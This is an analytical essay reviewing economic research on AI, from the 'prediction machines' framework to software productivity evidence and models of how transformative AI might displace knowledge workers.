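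To illustrate the harm, suppose a restaurant needs 60 units of fish in a slow week and 140 in a busy one, and orders 100 every week because it can't tell which is coming. It throws fish away in slow weeks and runs out in busy ones. An AI that predicts demand lets it order 60 or 140, but its supplier can ship only 100. The restaurant still runs out in busy weeks, and in slow weeks the supplier is left with the 40 units that the restaurant used to throw away. The supplier could sell its surplus to other customers, which would make the two businesses more modular, but they would lose the benefits of planning the menu and the catch together. To gain fully from the AI, the restaurant would have to share its forecasts early, and the supplier would have to expand its capacity.

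Real suppliers do not always suffer in this way. UCLA Anderson Review describes research that found that manufacturers' investment in AI benefited their supply chains, which the researchers attribute to the manufacturers' better forecasting and scheduling. They measured the investment by job advertisements for AI specialists, so some of the gain may come from good management in the firms that hire them. The finding fits the model if those manufacturers shared their plans.

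The model leaves out most of what makes reorganisation difficult. Its predictions and messages are always accurate, and both managers want whatever is best for the firm. It therefore doesn't cover cases such as an underwriter resisting a new strategy to protect the department.

### Evidence from software

Software is a good test of the argument because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at each stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Commits, which are saved batches of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% when developers also used interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work unsupervised. Releases, the packaged versions of a program, rose by only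 30%. That figure excludes unsupervised agents, which cannot release software themselves, so it is fairer to compare it with the 140% rise in commits.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and integrate it. Their formula implies that even an unlimited increase in one stage's output would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if human effort there stayed the same. The estimate is rough because they fitted it only to the results for autocomplete.

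In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blames the gap between commits and releases on workflows designed before AI, and recommends smaller teams and more attention to the late stages. This resembles the argument of *Power and Prediction*, but a bottleneck differs from a badly designed system, and either would produce the gap. If slow review is holding up releases, a tool that reviews code well could remove the problem, and firms could make large gains through a series of point solutions. On Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's account, by contrast, firms should gain from rearranging decisions even if the AI gets no better.

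Weak demand could also be limiting the gains, since a software firm that redesigned everything would still need customers. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no time for more apps.

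*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a single mid-sized software firm, whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues normally review before accepting. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise came from company-wide trends, and the paper's main estimate of the effect of AI is a gain of 46%. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

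The company also had to change how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. This is some evidence for the system view, because the firm could not have absorbed so much new code under its old review process. But it handled the extra code partly by giving review to AI, a remedy that also fits the bottleneck explanation. He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers. They found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

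The two studies disagree about how much learning contributes to the gains. He and colleagues found larger gains among developers with more accumulated use, but they could not separate this from improvements in the models. Their test for the effect of model releases found an effect in a month with no release that was as large as the effects of the real releases. Demirer and colleagues give most of the credit to better models, because the effect of the coding agent Claude Code jumped when a stronger model arrived, while the effect of autocomplete stayed flat when its model did not change. If they are right, some of the delay that looks like slow reorganisation comes from people waiting for better tools.

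### What would count against the theory

Defenders of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's argument can explain almost any disappointing result by saying that the organisation has not adapted yet, and can treat any rise in output from AI as evidence that it has. The electricity parallel makes the argument even harder to refute, because it allows 45 years for results to appear. To test the argument fairly, researchers would have to define redesign and measure how closely a firm's decisions depend on one another before they looked at the results.

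National statistics will not show whether productivity gains from AI came from redesigned systems or from better tools in unchanged ones. Syverson (2026) suggests checking whether productivity growth has risen more in sectors that use AI heavily, such as finance and information, than in sectors that use it little, such as construction. This could show whether AI is raising productivity, but not which kind of change produced the gains. Evidence on whole firms would be more useful, but McElheran (2026) notes that little evidence goes beyond single tasks and point solutions.

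The 2021 model makes two testable predictions. AI alone should help modular firms more than tightly connected ones, and better communication should be most valuable to tightly connected firms that use AI. In the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. That would support the first prediction if the newer projects were more modular, but the newer projects also used newer technology, and nobody measured how modular they were.

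A better test would compare tightly connected firms that have the same AI tools, some of which have also changed who makes which decisions and how they share predictions. If the reorganised firms gained no more than the others after several years, the theory would be wrong about the firms for which it predicts the largest gains. It would also be wrong if AI produced gains on the scale of electrification in firms that only added it to existing jobs.

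## Whether "prediction" understates general AI

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's view of AI rests on three premises:

1. Current AI works by prediction.
2. The way it works settles its economic role, so the effects of AI are the effects of cheaper prediction.
3. People will supply what prediction leaves out, above all judgment.

A critic can grant the first premise and deny the other two. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, but the finished system can write a contract, plan a project, operate a computer and solve mathematical problems that no one had solved before. An employer choosing between the system and a person cares what each can do, and can't infer the system's abilities just from knowing that it predicts words.

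### Critics outside Toronto

Few critics appear to have put this argument to the three economists directly. Laurence Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University, instead attacks the first premise in his long review, *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?* (2019). He complains that the book reduces current AI to prediction without defining AI. He points out that navigation software could find the shortest route on a stored map before it could predict traffic. Street traders in China take payment by phone, which involves no prediction, and he expects this to matter more to the world economy than driverless vehicles because it brings untaxed cash businesses into the tax system. These counterexamples are weak because Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb exclude software that follows hand-written rules from their definition. Kotlikoff also concedes that new work in AI may be almost all about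 prediction.

Reviewers had better arguments against the third premise. *Prediction Machines* suggests that a person might have to ride with a convoy of driverless trucks to deter thieves. Kotlikoff would use drones instead. Peter (2019), reviewing the book on the Bayesian Investor Blog, points out that the trucks would already carry cameras good enough to identify a thief. He expects the division between prediction and judgment to work well in the near term, but thinks machines could eventually learn most judgment too. He also complains that the book gives no clear reason for dismissing the worry that people will become as unemployable as horses did.

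The best arguments against the second premise come from writers who weren't discussing the Toronto economists. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls the emphasis on predicting the next word "a confusion of levels". At the level where a language model predicts the next word, a human brain predicts its next sensations. That doesn't mean an employer who hires a person is buying predictions of sensations.

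In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) define AI as technology that can do mental work nobody knows how to write down as rules, rather than as prediction. The key difference in their theory is that a person can apply such know-how only during their own working hours, whereas a firm can run as many copies of an AI as it has computers for. Hill keeps the distinction between prediction and judgment but adds a second price change, because generative AI also makes plausible documents, images and code cheap to produce.

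*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the clearest reason to doubt that the prediction mechanism determines the economics of AI. It distinguishes two ways of training a language model. Developers used to train models mainly to match human answers, which produces a system that spreads existing knowledge. A user who asks it once learns roughly what an expert thinks, and asking again adds little. Developers now also train models against results that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs faster, and these models can discover things nobody knew. It can then be worthwhile to use billions of words' worth of computing on one problem.

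The two kinds of model should also have different markets. In Cunningham's simple example, everyone can make the same good, and the person with the best method earns the difference between that method and the second best. If an AI teaches everyone the best method, total output stays the same and the profit disappears. If it finds a better method, output rises, and a sole owner of the new method can make a large profit. He therefore expects AI companies to sell old knowledge to everyone and to keep new knowledge for themselves or license it to partners. Both kinds of model predict in the Toronto sense, so a lower price for prediction cannot explain why their markets would differ.

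Hadfield (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, looks at systems that carry out long plans with little supervision. She notes that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms add to production. An agent that negotiates and buys on someone's behalf both predicts and acts, whereas the 2016 article listed action as a complement to prediction. Hadfield compares the designer's problem to that of an employer with an incomplete contract, since people still supply the agent's goals but can't specify in advance everything it should do.

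### The reply, and the opposite complaint

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb responded in November 2024. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, they argue that tools that write and draw are still prediction engines. To use them successfully, a firm therefore needs good, relevant data and people with good judgment, as it does when it uses AI to detect credit card fraud.

This is sensible advice to a manager who thinks a chatbot has stopped making statistical guesses. It is a weaker answer to a critic who accepts that the chatbot predicts but asks why the need for data and human judgment should last, since the mechanism alone doesn't show that it will. Cunningham thinks the need for new data varies by field. Where a problem has a simple underlying structure, an AI can get far by reasoning more about what people already know.

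Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb can apply the word "prediction" to any new ability, because they define it as filling in any missing information. A contract is missing text, and a proof supplies the missing answer to whether a statement is true. But this allows the opposite objection, that a definition broad enough to cover everything an AI might do explains little about AI. No prominent critic seems to have made this objection, though Goldfarb's interview with Justified Posteriors gives it some support. Seth Benzell asked him about "bleen" things, which look green until 2029 and then turn blue. No data from before 2029 could distinguish them from ordinary green things, and Benzell thought that choosing sensible categories might be a separate human skill. Goldfarb called choosing the wrong category a failure of prediction, and he said the same of events so unexpected that nobody had thought to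 assign them a probability.

A broad concept can still be useful. "Arithmetic" covers everything a computer does, and its falling price explained a good deal. But nobody could have predicted email or digital music from the price of arithmetic, and the Toronto economists had the same trouble with AI. Goldfarb admitted in the interview that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. *Prediction Machines* told managers to start by finding the prediction problems in their organisations, and he said people no longer think about using AI this way. He now gives more weight to another idea in the book, that people find unexpected uses for anything that becomes cheap. That is true, but it applies equally to steel and bandwidth, and it doesn't identify the uses in advance.

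### The 2025 workshop and its book

Less than a year after the reply, Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia organised a meeting that started from a different description of AI. NBER held it at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025, with money from the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft. Brynjolfsson asked the speakers to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI exists. He described it as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei means millions of systems that match or surpass the world's brightest people in almost every kind of mental work and run 10 to 100 times faster. Each speaker then had to work out how this would affect one part of the economy.

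Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, say that the 2019 book dealt mainly with narrow systems. They write that the change "from specialized prediction machines to potentially general-purpose cognitive systems" requires a new research agenda. Gans and Goldfarb did not co-write this introduction. Its claim is compatible with the view that general systems still work by prediction, but it is much harder to reconcile with the second premise, that cheap prediction is all that matters economically. If that premise were true, a machine that predicts more things would call for more of the old research rather than a new agenda.

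The sixteen chapters are mostly about what would still be scarce or unequal once machines could do nearly all mental work. Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Pascual Restrepo finds that wages may fall towards the cost of the computing needed to replicate a worker. In his baseline case, Charles Jones estimates that optimal spending on reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity is about 16% of GDP a year. Jens Ludwig and colleagues come closest to the older framework, but in their chapter the machine helps with judgment by guiding people towards choices they would endorse on reflection.

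The wider research agenda has also changed. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges", none of which concerns the price of prediction. They include growth and how people share its gains, economic rivalry between countries, the dangers of AI, and who gets to make decisions. The last of these overlaps with the argument of *Power and Prediction*.

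### Genius on demand

In their own chapter, *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model what an unlimited supply of geniuses would do to knowledge workers. They illustrate what they mean by a genius with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann. He was asked how far a fly travels if it shuttles at 15 miles an hour between two cyclists who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each. The quick way is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly travels 15 miles. Von Neumann answered at once, and when someone said he must know the trick, he replied that he had summed the infinite series. A genius in the model likewise works out the answer from scratch, while a routine worker extends what people already know.

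Questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, and people know the answer only to the one in the middle. The distance d from that point to any other question is therefore at most 0.5. Answers drift at random along the line, so the known answer is a worse guide to distant questions, and the variance of a routine worker's best guess equals d. A perfect answer is worth 1, and an error reduces this by its square divided by q, which measures how much inaccuracy people can tolerate. On average a routine worker produces

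1 − d/q

up to distance q. Beyond that the guess would do more harm than good, so the worker gives no answer and produces 0. Agrawal and colleagues assume that q is below 0.5, which leaves some questions out of routine workers' reach.

Geniuses always find the exact answer, but the effort grows with the square of the distance. A human genius produces 1 − ηd² and an AI genius produces 1 − η_AI·d², where a higher η means a less efficient genius. Human geniuses are scarce and AI ones are unlimited. With q = 0.4, η = 2 and η_AI = 3, the values are:

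| Distance from known answer (d) | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before AI arrives, a manager assigns the few human geniuses to the questions where they add the most beyond what routine workers could do. In this example, those questions are at a distance of 0.4, where routine workers first become useless and a genius still produces 0.68. Questions further out take a genius more effort, and routine workers can do part of the job on closer ones.

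When AI geniuses arrive, the manager at first leaves routine workers where they are, a delay like the slow reorganisation in *Power and Prediction*. Human geniuses move to the most distant questions, and AI takes over the nearer part of the human geniuses' old work, along with questions that nobody used to answer. Later the manager reassigns everyone. At a distance of 0.2, a routine worker yields 0.5 and an AI yields 0.88, so the manager gives the question to the AI.

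An AI beats a routine worker whenever η_AI·d² is smaller than d/q. This condition is hardest to meet at the edge of the routine workers' range, where d equals q, so AI displaces all of them if η_AI is at most 1/q². This limit is 6.25 in the example, and it is always above 4 because q is below 0.5. An AI that can produce something of value across the whole line, out to a distance of 0.5, must have an η_AI of at most 4, so it displaces every routine worker.

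Routine workers can lose all their work even when AI is far less efficient than a human genius, although the abstract says only that this may happen "if AI efficiency approaches human genius efficiency". With η at 0.5 and η_AI at 4, the AI is eight times as costly as a human genius at every distance and still displaces all the routine workers. With a less efficient AI (η_AI at 8) and q still at 0.4, routine workers keep only the questions between 0.3125 and 0.4, the hardest ones they can do. They lose the easy questions because an AI answers those at almost no cost in the model, which includes neither wages nor a price for computing.

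The model also leaves out costly judgment, the human contribution on which the older theory relied. In the 2019 chapter, someone had to work out, at some cost, what each result was worth. Here a right answer is always worth 1, and the manager already knows q, the measure of how bad mistakes are. The manager still has to decide who should answer each question, but does so perfectly and at no cost.

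Prediction has also shifted from the AI to the routine worker, who estimates an unknown answer from known information, while the AI creates knowledge. A defender could still call the AI's answer a prediction under the broad definition, but the results depend on the distinction between predicting from existing knowledge and creating new knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues end by hoping that AI will prove most valuable as a tool that people combine with their own ethical judgment and understanding of context, a case they leave to future research.

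### Garicano on what stays scarce

In his comment on this chapter, *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Luis Garicano (2025) objects that comparing a person with a cheaper machine shows only who should do one task, and that wages also depend on what is scarce once AI is everywhere. Using Ide and Talamàs's model, he argues that this depends on whether AI can finish a job without a person and whether computing power or worthwhile problems run out first.

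If there are more problems than computers can handle, computing power has a price, and people earn wages because each problem they solve saves computing power. If computing power is plentiful and AI can work alone, problems become scarce. Whoever owns them collects the income, and everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. If computing power is plentiful but every job still needs a person, for judgment, accountability or a physical act, all income goes to workers. Their wages become more equal, because expertise adds less when everyone has a capable free assistant. Garicano puts radiology in this third case. The case includes judgment, which "Genius on Demand" left out, as one reason a job might need a person.

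The number of problems can also grow. Garicano assumes that an entrepreneur can turn a vague need into a task an AI can attempt by specifying it, supplying the data and arranging for someone to check the result. Suppose an AI solves 80% of the tasks it attempts, each solution is worth 1, and preparing a task costs 0.3. Entrepreneurs then create tasks until computing power is scarce again, at a price of 0.5 per attempt, and people keep earning wages. If preparation costs 0.9, nobody creates new tasks. Garicano concludes that people become redundant only if AI is autonomous, computing power exceeds the supply of problems, and new problems are expensive to define.

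This is a gap in "Genius on Demand", where the supply of questions is fixed. But Garicano proves only that wages stay above zero, and a positive wage can still be too low to live on, which was Peter's worry about horses. In Garicano's model, wages depend on how much computing time a person saves, which is close to Restrepo's finding that wages fall towards the cost of computing.

### Who keeps the frontier

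In "Genius on Demand" people keep the most distant questions because Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is no more efficient than a human genius. A human's advantage over an AI is (η_AI − η)d², which grows with distance only if η_AI is larger than η. They justify the assumption by saying AI may need more resources than the best people do, but offer no evidence. Swapping the two values in the table gives the AI 0.5 at the far end and the human 0.25. Since AI is unlimited, the manager would then have no reason to give people any questions except the one whose answer everybody knows. Ide and Talamàs allow for an AI as knowledgeable as the experts, and find that it moves some human problem-solvers back into routine work, though the most knowledgeable people still gain by using it.

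Some recent discoveries are hard to reconcile with the assumption. Cunningham cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models improve a program by rewriting its code. It found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres, and new, provably correct algorithms that beat the best known ones on several problems in mathematics and computer science. Another system, TTT-Discover, set a record on Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem in mathematics and wrote code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best.

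On these questions AI improved on the best known answers, which one would not expect if people kept their advantage at the frontier of knowledge. But these improvements don't measure η or η_AI, since that would require comparing the resources each side used. If a company uses enough computing to generate billions of words on one problem, its AI may be less efficient than a human genius and still find a better answer first.

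People also have to choose the problem for these systems and decide what counts as a better answer. The model in "Genius on Demand" cannot represent this contribution, because each question arrives ready-made and goes to a single worker. The systems work best on problems where a computer can score each attempt, so the work that people keep may depend less on how far a question lies from existing knowledge than on whether anyone can easily check the answer.
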